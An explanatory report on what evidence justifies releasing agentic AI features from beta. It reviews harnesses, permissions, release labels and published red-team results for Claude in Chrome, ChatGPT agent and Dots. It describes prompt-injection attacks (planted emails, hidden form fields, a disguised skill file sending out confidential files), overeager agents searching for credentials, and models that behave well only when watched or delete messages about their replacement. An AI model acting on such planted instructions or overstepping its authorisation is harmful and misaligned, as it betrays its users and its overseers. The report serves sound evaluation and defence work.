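# What evidence should justify promoting an agentic AI feature out of beta

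## What changes when an agentic feature leaves beta?

An agentic feature is a product function in which an AI model uses tools to act on a user's behalf. It can browse the web with the user's logins, send email, edit files or run commands on a computer, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text for the user to act on. In a report on agentic risk that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call this ability to act on connected systems the one important difference from earlier generative AI.

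Developers usually release agentic features in steps. A small group first gets an unfinished version, called something like a research preview or beta. Later the company offers a finished product to all eligible users, and it may then turn the feature on for people who never asked for it. Each step exposes more people to the feature's faults, so someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The name of a step is a poor guide to what evidence it requires.

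### One request, from prompt to effect

Suppose a user types "draft replies to my email". A language model cannot open a mailbox itself. It produces text, and some of that text is a tool call, which is a single request to act or to fetch something, such as a list of unread messages. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness passes the user's request to the model, runs the tools the model calls, and feeds back the results, repeating this until the model ends the turn with a message to the user.

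For the email request, the harness sends the first tool call through an integration, which gives the agent access to an outside service such as Gmail. (Some products call it a connector, an app or a plugin.) The integration returns the text of the messages, which is added to the model's input. A few rounds later, the model repeatedly calls a tool that saves drafts, then reports that four replies are ready. The drafts folder now contains four new items. An agent's closing message is often a less important output than the changes it has made. OpenAI points out that Codex's main output is frequently the code it has already changed on the user's machine.

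Permissions determine what an agent may read or change and whether it must ask first. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* explains that the harness checks these permissions before an action runs. If an email feature can only read mail and save drafts, the user still has to send each message. If the feature also has permission to send, it can misread a request and email a stranger.

Developers then add safeguards, which are checks that can stop or limit a harmful action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an agent that worked in a web browser, describes several that apply to email. In one example, a user asked Operator to request a password reset by email, and Operator wrote the message and asked whether to send it. On email sites, a "watch mode" paused Operator whenever the user went idle or left the page. A separate monitor checked the screen for planted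 instructions and paused Operator if it found any.

### Why the model is the wrong thing to approve

Suppose one of those unread messages contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements. An agent that can only save drafts can at worst write a bad draft, which the user has a chance to catch, but one that can send email may forward the statements. The model is the same in both cases, so evaluating the model alone cannot show whether the feature is safe.

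In January 2025, OpenAI released a computer-using model inside Operator. In March it offered the model to developers through its API, the interface by which outside programs call a model, and added a list of new risks to the system card. Developers could now run the model outside a browser, where it was less reliable. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a full desktop computer. A successful attack could also do more damage on a user's own operating system than in a browser. Developers could rewrite the model's standing instructions, which made its rules easier to get around, and they could automate spam or fraud in bulk. OpenAI's earlier tests were still valid for Operator, but the API version was a different product. OpenAI commissioned new red teaming for the added risks, in which testers deliberately attack a system or provoke its failures. It then released the API version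 as a research preview to selected developers.

Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, argues that a model should be evaluated together with its tools, memory, permissions and recovery procedures. In one example Liu cites, GPT-3.5, an old model, went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of coding problems when developers put it in a loop that let it revise its work. It then outscored the stronger GPT-4 answering in a single attempt. On WildClawBench, a more recent benchmark, results also change when the harness varies and the task and workspace stay fixed. These results measure how well agents finish tasks, and they bear on harm only by analogy. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* applies the same idea directly to safety. It divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and says that a loose setting in any of the last three can leave a well-trained model open to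 exploitation.

Better models ignore hidden text more reliably, but the tools they have still matter. In the tests that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes, attack success rates differed between text tools and browser tasks. The model is also part of the feature. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list four model launches between July 24 and September 28, 2026. A feature that a review board approved in midsummer may run on a different model by autumn, and the old evidence would then cover a combination of model and tools that is no longer in use.

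### Four causes of harmful action

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why the company's coding agent might do something dangerous. The same reasons apply to other agents with little change.

The first is overeager action, in which the agent exceeds what the user authorised in pursuit of the user's goal. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of such events, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. An email agent that deletes three years of receipts when asked to tidy an inbox would be another example.

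An honest mistake is a misjudgement about what an action will touch. Anthropic's example is an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. In OpenAI's tests, Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient. Some cases could count as either honest mistakes or overeagerness. In one from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

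Prompt injection brings in an outsider. Someone hides instructions in content the agent will read, meaning to turn it against its user's wishes. OpenAI illustrates this with an email whose subject line ordered Operator to open it at once and whose text told the agent to fill in a survey. (Operator asked the user first.)

The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. For example, an email agent might quietly delete messages about replacing it. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tested every model for it.

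Anthropic's list leaves out users who want to do harm. OpenAI's Operator card reasonably treats them as a separate class of risk, because an agent that sends a thousand scam emails on request has not malfunctioned. The promotion question is mostly about incidents, meaning events in real use in which the agent caused, or nearly caused, harm the user did not ask for. An incident count means little without severities, since OpenAI's examples of model mistakes range from a typo in a sent email to a large transfer to the wrong party.

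A beta is good at exposing overeager actions and honest mistakes, because giving the agent real work is enough to trigger them and they can be common enough to show up quickly. Before launch, OpenAI ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling expected use and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and included the misdirected email, two bulk removals of email labels and a medication reminder with the wrong date. A beta can miss errors like that last one, because the reminder looks like any other and a tester who does not notice the date will not report it.

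A beta may not attract anyone who attempts prompt injection, so three months without an incident could mean that the defences work or that nobody thought a few thousand testers worth attacking. Developers therefore run their own test attacks. After one red-team session found new attacks on Operator, OpenAI raised the share of test injections its monitor caught from 79% to 99% within a day. Ordinary beta testing would probably not have exposed that gap. The usual measure in such tests is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. The rate's meaning depends partly on whether the attacker was adaptive and whether the test was held out. An adaptive attacker, human or automated, changes the attack in response to the defences it meets. A held-out test uses cases the developer has not seen and could not tune against.

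A misaligned model is harder to catch, both in testing and in a monitored beta. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues list evaluations that still work on such models among their research priorities. A model that behaved well only while watched would pass a closely monitored beta, so finding it requires tests designed to detect that behavior.

### What companies promise at each stage

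The release labels come from ordinary software, where they mainly determine who may use a product and what the seller owes them. In Google Cloud's definitions, which are among the clearer ones published, early access is for a closed group of invited testers, and the product may never ship. A beta product is ready for broader testing and use. It usually comes with no obligation to provide technical support and no service-level agreement, which is a contractual promise about how well the service will run. Google Cloud also has a "preview" stage, meant for test environments unless otherwise stated. Beta and preview each last about six months on average. A generally available product is open to all customers, ready for production use (real work on live systems) and covered by a service-level agreement where one applies, though Google limits some generally available releases on its Maps platform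 to a small group of customers.

Microsoft (2025) offers previews, including those of its agent-building tool Copilot Studio, "with all faults" and outside its service-level agreements and warranty. Previews may come without customer support, and Microsoft may withdraw them without notice. Previews of generative AI features are not for live use unless the product documentation allows it, and Microsoft caps its liability for the earliest previews at $5,000. In its November 2026 terms for Azure, its cloud platform, Microsoft limits research and other early-access previews to internal testing unless the documentation permits other uses.

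A customer gains something when a feature leaves beta, but the gain has little to do with mistakes an agent might make. A service can meet all its uptime promises while its agent deletes the wrong folder. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) show this fairly clearly. Beta services come "as-is", with no warranty or indemnity. A separate clause on agentic features makes users responsible for the agent's actions, for overseeing it and for any purchases it makes, and does not distinguish between beta and finished products.

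A developer's warnings often reveal more about what it believes a feature will do than a label such as "beta" or "research preview" does. Anthropic released auto mode, which lets an automated check replace many of Claude Code's approval prompts, as a research preview. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) advised people to use the feature in isolated environments because some risky actions might still get through.

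One product can also carry several labels at once. Anthropic released Cowork, which brings the abilities of its coding agent to office work, as a research preview for its Max plan on January 12, 2026, and extended it to the Pro plan four days later. It then added computer use, which lets Claude point and click on the user's screen, as a separate research preview before declaring Cowork generally available on April 9. In July it added remote sessions in beta. Bengio and colleagues note that agents blur the stages that standards bodies drew up for earlier AI systems, partly because tests before deployment are poor predictors of how an agent behaves in use.

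"On by default" is a setting rather than a release label. Users get the feature unless they turn it off, and a company can combine the setting with any label. Microsoft planned a security display for Copilot Studio that would be on by default for every agent, with public preview in June 2025 and general availability a month later. Little was at stake because the display mostly showed information.

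### Four changes behind the word "promotion"

Leaving beta can mean any of four changes to the feature's use. For the email agent they look like this:

| Change | In the email feature | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| More users | From a few thousand volunteers to every subscriber | People unlike the volunteers do not suffer more incidents, or worse ones |
| More access | From saving drafts to sending | How often sending goes wrong, how badly, and what an attacker could do with it |
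| Fewer approvals | From asking before each message to sending unprompted | What the approval step used to catch, and what catches it now |
| New default | From a switch users turn on to one they must turn off | People who never chose the feature know it is running and are no worse off than before |

The changes that come with leaving beta often happen while a feature is still labeled beta. Anthropic, for example, opened Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, to more subscription plans while keeping it in beta. A staged rollout is the natural way to reach a larger audience. The developer releases the feature to a small share of users first and widens access only while measurements stay within set limits.

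An increase in access is easier to overlook because the product keeps its name. In July 2026, Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector, which until then could only read and search, gained tools to send email, manage calendars and update files. Administrators had to consent to the new permissions and switch the tools on, which is a sensible safeguard. But a spotless record of searching mailboxes is almost no evidence that the connector can be trusted to send email. A search error usually leads to a wrong answer at worst, while users lose control of a message once it is sent.

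Before removing approvals, a developer should measure how much they reduce risk. OpenAI estimated that Operator's confirmation questions cut the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. If that is right, removing them would undo most of the reduction unless another check replaced them. The estimate also depends on people reading the questions before they click, and many may not.

Making a feature the default changes who uses it. Auto mode became generally available on July 10, 2026, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans on August 14, though Enterprise customers still had to opt in. During those five weeks, everyone using it had either chosen it or worked for an organisation that had. Afterwards, the users included people who had never read about it. The record from people who opted in is weak evidence of how these new users will supervise an agent.

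Developers also make several of these changes on the same day. When Cowork moved to the web and phones in July 2026, its scheduled tasks also became able to run with none of the user's devices online. Incident rates from the months when it ran only on the user's computer would be weak evidence for the new version, even though Cowork had been generally available since April.

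## What evidence have developers published at promotion?

Anthropic has published more about the promotion of Claude in Chrome than most developers publish about any agentic feature. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets the model read pages, click, type and fill in forms under the user's logins. It went from a pilot in August 2025 to a beta in November and general availability in August 2026, and Anthropic released test results at each stage. All of those results concern prompt injection, only one of the four causes of harmful action.

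### Claude in Chrome from pilot to general availability

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the tests behind a pilot with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan. The company asked for participants whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Testers ran 123 attack cases covering 29 scenarios, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without the new safeguards. In one case, an email posing as a notice from an employer asked for a mailbox clean-up and said no further confirmation was necessary, and Claude deleted the user's messages. New safeguards, including better standing instructions for the model, reduced the success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields hidden from people but readable by an agent, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

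About one attack in nine still worked. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that ordinary users could judge the risk. Most pilot users were probably safer than the figure suggests. As Willison also noted, Anthropic ran its tests in an optional autonomous mode, whereas by default Claude asked before publishing anything, buying anything or sharing personal data. Anthropic had also blocked financial sites. It wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but it gave no number and announced no other release criterion.

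Three months later, Anthropic moved the extension to beta and opened it to everyone on the Max plan. By then it was using a different test, in which an automated adaptive attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's new model at the time, succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% of the time with the improved safeguards. Anthropic said that these improvements had informed its decision to expand access, but that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

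In its November results, Anthropic also reported how the pilot's original safeguards performed against the new adaptive attacker. Those safeguards had roughly halved the attack success rate in August, but against this attacker they reduced it from 13.8% to 10.7% for Sonnet 4, an older model, and only from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5.

Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available on every paid plan in August 2026 and changed its test again. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in an evaluation first developed at the time of the pilot succeeded against any of three current models, even with the extra safeguards switched off. Anthropic retired that evaluation as saturated and moved to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

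| Release step | Test | Model | Attack success without safeguards | Attack success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Beta, November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| General availability, August 2026 | Attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the best safeguards of November 2025 |
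| General availability, August 2026 | Attacks from professional red-teamers | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 | 3.8% for Opus 5 | 0% for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, 0.3% for Fable 5 |

The two results for Opus 4.5 are the most informative in this record. The model's attack success rate was 1.4% in November 2025 and 16.7% nine months later, with the strongest safeguards available at the time of the beta. The attacks had improved, and safeguards that once stopped more than four-fifths of otherwise successful attacks now stopped about one in twenty. The two tests are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic ran the later one with extended thinking turned on and a new grading method. But the new method includes manual review and produces fewer false positives, so it would tend to lower the rate. Most of the increase probably comes from the better attacks.

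So the beta figure measured how the extension fared against one attacker and was a poor guide to its resistance to a better one. The same may be true of the 0% to 0.3% reported at general availability. Anthropic says that all the remaining successful attacks were low in severity and that prompt injection keeps changing.

Anthropic deserves credit for choosing to run the old configuration on the new test. The result makes both the improvement and the risk to beta users look much larger. Readers who saw only the fall from 1.4% to 0.3% would conclude that a fairly safe product had become slightly safer.

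### Two promotions in one announcement

In the August 2026 release, Anthropic also introduced automatic approval, which removed most of the extension's approval prompts on the same day the extension gained more users. As in Claude Code's auto mode, an automated classifier blocks any proposed action that does not match the user's request. Users can switch automatic approval off and approve actions by hand.

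The published tests bear on both changes because Anthropic ran the newest models with the approval classifier on. They cover attackers planting instructions in a page, but not Claude's own errors, such as misreading a request and ordering two of something, or tidying up a shared calendar that nobody asked it to touch. A person approving each step might have caught those errors, but the announcement doesn't include how often the classifier catches them. It also doesn't include the share of proposed actions that beta users turned down, which would have been a natural measure of how useful the prompts were.

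Making both changes at once also makes later evidence harder to interpret. If harmful actions become more common after August 2026, the cause could be newer users choosing riskier tasks or nobody approving the steps. Anthropic could have separated these effects by opening the extension to every plan with manual approval first and adding automatic approval a month or two later.

Access has also widened. During the pilot, Claude could not open financial sites. Anthropic's help page for the feature, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, stated in November 2026 that Claude asks for permission before visiting them. The same page reported an attack success rate below 0.08% for another model, Opus 4.8, on an internal test that combines known techniques. This seems to be the adaptive attacker of November 2025, which would make it the older and easier kind of test.

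The help page gives more cautious advice than the launch announcement. The announcement recommends the extension for internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals, using the logins a worker already has. The help page strongly advises against using it with work accounts that hold sensitive company data, and recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. It also warns against using the extension with financial accounts, legal documents and medical information, much as Anthropic had warned the first 1,000 testers. That advice had changed very little over a year in which attack rates fell. In November the page still described the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser".

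### From Operator to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a comparable move a year earlier, when it turned the Operator preview into a feature of ChatGPT. Before that, in May 2025, it had replaced the GPT-4o model in Operator with a version of o3, a reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) reported in an addendum to o3's system card that 20% of test injections succeeded against the new model before any monitor intervened, compared with 23% for the old one. The new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, up from 92%. The main defence, a monitor, stayed the same.

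ChatGPT agent followed in July. It combined Operator's visual browser with a research tool, a terminal (a command line on which the agent can run code) and integrations with services such as Google Drive. OpenAI expected it to reach more people than Operator had. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with both versions of Operator on five measures of how well each resists injection and avoids mistakes, with higher scores being better.

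| Measure | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 | Operator with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Resists leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Resists fetching private data and leaking it | 67% | 75% | 58% |
| Asks the user before a relevant action | 91.0% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 98% | 92% |

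The new agent beat the o3 version of Operator on only one of the five tests. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, so gaps of a point or two could easily be chance. It also says that flaws in the confirmation test make the 91.0% result an underestimate. The other two gaps are harder to dismiss. The new agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as moving money between accounts, compared with 98% for Operator, so it failed about five times as often. It also failed 33% of the tests for what OpenAI calls active data exfiltration, up from 25%. In this attack, the agent has to find the sensitive information before handing it over, and the product's new integrations gave an attacker more to find.

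As OpenAI points out, these scores describe the model alone. The case for release rested largely on the safeguards around it. In tests, the agent asked the user before every financial transaction and every change to document permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. It also passed eight manual tests for accidental sharing of sensitive data. Several cybersecurity organisations attacked the product before launch, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

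OpenAI also held on to some limits at launch:

- Operator's watch mode stayed on in sensitive places such as email and bank accounts.
- ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was off for the agent, so an injected instruction could not extract anything from it.
- The terminal could make only simple fetch requests, for images and certain datasets such as official statistics. A hijacked agent would have had trouble using it to send stolen files out.

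This is a sensible response to a weak score. If a model fails a third of the tests for fetching and leaking data, the developer can give it access to less data and fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI said that it might revisit each of the three limits, but it did not say what evidence would justify lifting them.

Some of the most useful evidence came after the launch. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, had early access to the agent and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the CAISI team found two traditional software security flaws. The flaws seemed useless at first because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computers the agent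 could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other sites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A score for the model's resistance to attack could not have revealed these flaws, because they were in the ordinary software around the model.

OpenAI also relied on the July system card for ChatGPT agent when it launched a second product, the Atlas browser, in October 2025. The launch announcement mostly referred readers to that card for information on prompt injection, according to Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI's head of security posted more detail soon afterwards. But the card described an agent on a computer that OpenAI hosted, whereas Atlas put an agent inside the user's own browser. OpenAI has since called prompt injection an open challenge for agents of this kind.

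### Dots and the products with thinner records

OpenAI's newest agentic feature, Dots, is an always-on assistant that looks for work to do without waiting for a request. It launched on September 29, 2026 for Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and as a beta for enterprise customers whose administrators turn it on. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes the limits OpenAI announced. When a dot does research unprompted, it uses read-only tools, so it cannot send messages or change anything in a connected app. Any follow-up action goes through a separate check, purchases need the user's approval, and users must change passwords themselves.

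Dots runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's resistance to prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, roughly an eighteenfold drop in failures. An outside company, Gray Swan, also tested the model. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has dropped tests that recent models had saturated, including one for the connectors that a dot relies on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic workplace tests, but gives no rates. Both documents date from almost four weeks before Dots launched, though OpenAI added an appendix on Dots to the system card on launch day.

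Nine weeks later, OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that the company gave a reason related to computing costs: more efficient models had made the expansion possible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Ortiz in September that a limited rollout would also help the company learn how people use the feature, but her report of the expansion mentions no such findings. In the same update, Dots gained the ability to sign in to websites through a password manager. Enterprise teams can try it at no extra cost until January 13, 2027, when OpenAI will turn it on by default. OpenAI may well have internal conditions that could delay the switch, but the only public condition is the date, which it announced six weeks ahead, before the trial could have produced any results.

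Most other developers have published less than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the public documentation of 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. The AI Agent Index website counts 13 agents that work at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers have disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those. These counts cover only public documents, and a company may show its test results to large customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

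Perplexity's browser, Comet, is the starkest case in the Index of an autonomous agent with little published safety evidence. Once a user gives it a task, it works alone, and the user can't easily intervene until it finishes. Staufer and colleagues found published research by Perplexity on defending against prompt injection, but no safety evaluation of Comet and no third-party testing. Outside researchers did test Comet, however, and showed in 2025 that it could treat text on a malicious page as commands, and that crafted web addresses could extract data from connected services.

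Makers of business platforms tend to publish security certifications instead, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These concern how a company protects data and provide little evidence of how an agent will handle an ambiguous request. The Index lists no system card for the agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, although they can start work when an email arrives and finish without human involvement. Staufer and colleagues also list Copilot Studio among eight products with known incidents or reported security concerns. Their survey covers Copilot Studio as a whole and does not single out its computer-use tool. It excludes GitHub Copilot because that product only writes code.

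In the table below, "not disclosed" means that the developer's launch documents don't include the information. "Not checked" means that the developer may or may not have published it.

| Product and date | Test results | Incident rate in beta | Threshold fixed in advance | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | 0% to 0.3% attack success on the newest models, all safeguards on | Not disclosed | "Much closer to zero", with no number | Outside red-teamers supplied attacks; separate results not disclosed |
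| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 67% to 99.5% resistance across four injection tests, model alone | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for injection or mistakes | Several security organisations, details withheld; CAISI found two flaws after release |
| Dots, September to December 2026 | 99.79% resistance to prompt injection, for the underlying model | Not checked | Not checked | Gray Swan, for the underlying model |
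| Perplexity Comet, end of 2025 | None found by Staufer and colleagues | Not checked | Not checked | None found |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, end of 2025 | No agent-specific system card | Not checked | Not checked | None documented |
| GitHub's coding agent, Google's browsing agent in Chrome, Amazon Nova Act | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### Incident rates and thresholds

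The gap in the incident column is odd, because developers usually run a beta to find out what happens in real use. Anthropic justified its pilot by saying that internal testing cannot reproduce how people browse, and it expected to find unsafe behavior that controlled tests had missed. It evidently found something, because by August 2026 the attack library it uses in training included examples from real-world monitoring. But Anthropic did not report in the announcement how many attacks it found through monitoring, how many succeeded, or how many sessions the beta included.

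During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, OpenAI saw unwanted behavior that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had observed, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access with monitoring. OpenAI did this before release, but the method would work equally well in a public beta, and a developer could publish counts of the unwanted behavior.

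Without published failure rates, the public mostly hears about single cases. TechSpot reports that Muse, Meta's personal agent, gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace and invited them over. This serious incident shows that the failure is possible, but not whether it happens once in ten thousand tasks or once in ten million.

Anthropic judged that an attack success rate of 1.4% was good enough for a beta and that 0.3% was good enough for general availability. Both judgments may have been right, but because Anthropic named no threshold beforehand, nobody outside the company can tell what result would have stopped either release. A useful threshold has to specify the attacker as well as the rate. If Anthropic had promised in August 2025 to hold the extension back until attack success fell below 2%, Opus 4.5 would have met that threshold in November with 1.4%. On the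 test Anthropic adopted the following year, the same model with the same generation of safeguards would have missed it by more than 14 percentage points.

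## How much do red-team results prove?

A release threshold has to specify both the attacker and the attacks tried. Suppose a developer reports that 1% of attacks succeeded against its email agent. If every attack arrived in the body of a message, that figure is weak evidence of how well the agent resists attacks that arrive another way, such as in a calendar invitation.

### Counting what a red team has covered

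Coverage is the share of possible routes to harm that testers have tried. Testers can measure it with a grid in which each cell combines a tool an attacker could misuse, the untrusted content that could carry the attack, the harmful outcome, and the permission setting in force at the time.

Suppose an agent can send mail, delete mail and edit a calendar. Outsiders can feed it text through an email body, an attachment or a calendar invitation. The developer worries about private data reaching a stranger, unwanted messages going out in the user's name, and lost mail or appointments. The user can have the agent ask before every change, ask only before sending, or never ask. Three actions, three channels, three harms and three approval settings make 81 combinations, but some can't happen. For example, deleting a message doesn't leak it.

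| Tool | Private data reaches a stranger | Unwanted message in the user's name | Lost mail or appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send mail | Possible | Possible | No |
| Delete mail | No | No | Possible |
| Edit calendar | Possible, in an invitation's notes | Possible, as an invitation | Possible |

That leaves six pairs of tool and outcome. Each could begin from three kinds of content under three permission settings, which makes 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 cells, even for this small agent. If the developer connects a cloud drive, the agent gains a tool that can share or delete files (two more pairs) and a fourth kind of content, shared documents. The grid then grows to 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 cells.

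Suppose a red team runs ten attacks in each of the original 54 cells, and 10 of the 540 succeed, for an attack success rate of 1.9%. Those successes could be spread across ten cells, or they could all fall in one cell, where the agent acts without asking and a calendar invitation makes it send private mail to a stranger every time. The rate is the same either way, but it matters less than it would if attackers picked cells at random. A developer who finds a cell that always fails shouldn't release the feature with that setting.

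Untested cells are a bigger problem because the rate doesn't reflect them. Ten thousand attacks through message bodies, all against an agent that never asks, would cover at most 6 of the 54 cells. Outsiders sometimes find the gaps quickly. According to VentureBeat, days after Anthropic launched Cowork, researchers at PromptArmor hid instructions in a file disguised as a document that teaches the agent a skill, and planted it in a folder that a user had connected. Claude sent the user's confidential files out through Anthropic's API domain, which the product's network restrictions allowed. The attack worked on Opus 4.5, which had let through only 1.4% of attacks in Anthropic's browser test two months earlier. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without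 the user clicking on anything.

A grid also contains only what somebody thought to list. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts email. The planted text tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, but the attack has no column in the table above because it leaks nothing, sends no message and deletes no mail. The grid is also limited to prompt injection. To test for overeager actions and honest mistakes, a developer would replace the untrusted content with ordinary requests, including vague ones.

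Some successful attacks also matter more than others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's testers at CAISI, reports results for five tasks that an attacker might make a hijacked agent carry out. They ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the results for individual tasks are more useful. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often and would give an attacker control of the machine. The file theft worked much less often, but CAISI rightly warned against ignoring it for that reason.

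### Coding, browsing and computer use

Developers' own results show that attack success can differ widely between surfaces, the kinds of environment an agent works in, such as a code repository, a web browser or a whole desktop. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports attack success separately for each surface, as does its card for Sonnet 4.6. Such breakdowns were unusual. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without a breakdown by surface, and that Google's for Gemini 3 gave only improvements over earlier models.

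Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, Gray Swan's automated adaptive attacker, which had up to 200 attempts to refine its attack on each goal. For browsing, Anthropic's own attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. The figures below are for extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Surface | Opus 4.6, one attempt | Opus 4.6, repeated attempts | Sonnet 4.6, one attempt | Sonnet 4.6, repeated attempts |
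|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards (200 attempts) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Browser, no safeguards (10 attempts) | 0.29% | 2.06% | 0.24% | 1.29% |
| Computer use, no safeguards (200 attempts) | 17.8% | 78.6% | 12.0% | 42.9% |
| Computer use, with safeguards (200 attempts) | 9.7% | 57.1% | 8.0% | 50.0% |

In red-team tests, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded when it ran as a coding agent, but an attacker who kept trying achieved more than half of the goals when it ran as a desktop agent with its safeguards on. A single figure for Opus 4.6 can't describe both products, and a clean record in one is poor evidence for releasing the other.

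Part of the gap comes from the attacker, though. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had reached 0% on the previous computer-use test, so Anthropic and Gray Swan built a stronger version. Opus 4.6 also scored 0% on the old version, so with the older attacker the desktop would have looked as safe as the code repository. Anthropic describes no such upgrade to the coding test, and it wrote in the Sonnet 4.6 card that it was investing in stronger adversaries for future models. It also expects real computer-use attacks to succeed less often than these did, because the test scenarios are simple and the agent can always find the planted text.

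In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI scores three versions of the model on resistance to known attacks, where 1.000 means that every attack failed. For attacks that arrive through connectors, Sol and Terra score 1.000 and Luna scores 0.999. For attacks that arrive through search and function calls (another name for tool calls), Sol scores 0.910, Terra 0.946 and Luna 0.897. About one in eleven of these attacks therefore worked on Sol, compared with none through connectors. But OpenAI says that the search and function-call attacks are improved versions of the connector attacks, so here too it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the route the attacks take.

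A fairer comparison would have the same attackers test every surface. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues report comes close. Its contestants succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents using text-based tools, 3.13% against computer-use agents and 2.51% against coding agents. Some models didn't follow that order. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more often in computer use (1.1%) than with text-based tools (0.6%), as did attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% and 8.9%). A developer therefore has to test its own agent on each surface rather than rely on a general ranking.

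### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test replays a stored collection of attacks. It takes few resources to run and lets people compare products. But a developer can train a model on such attacks until none in the collection work, and an adaptive attacker would then write new ones.

An early CAISI test compared existing attacks with new ones developed for a particular model. It used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking, and an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using a random sample of the office tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings,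 which the team had not used to develop them. These numbers should not be applied to a current agent, but they show how badly a low score on old attacks can mislead, even for what was then one of the most resistant models.

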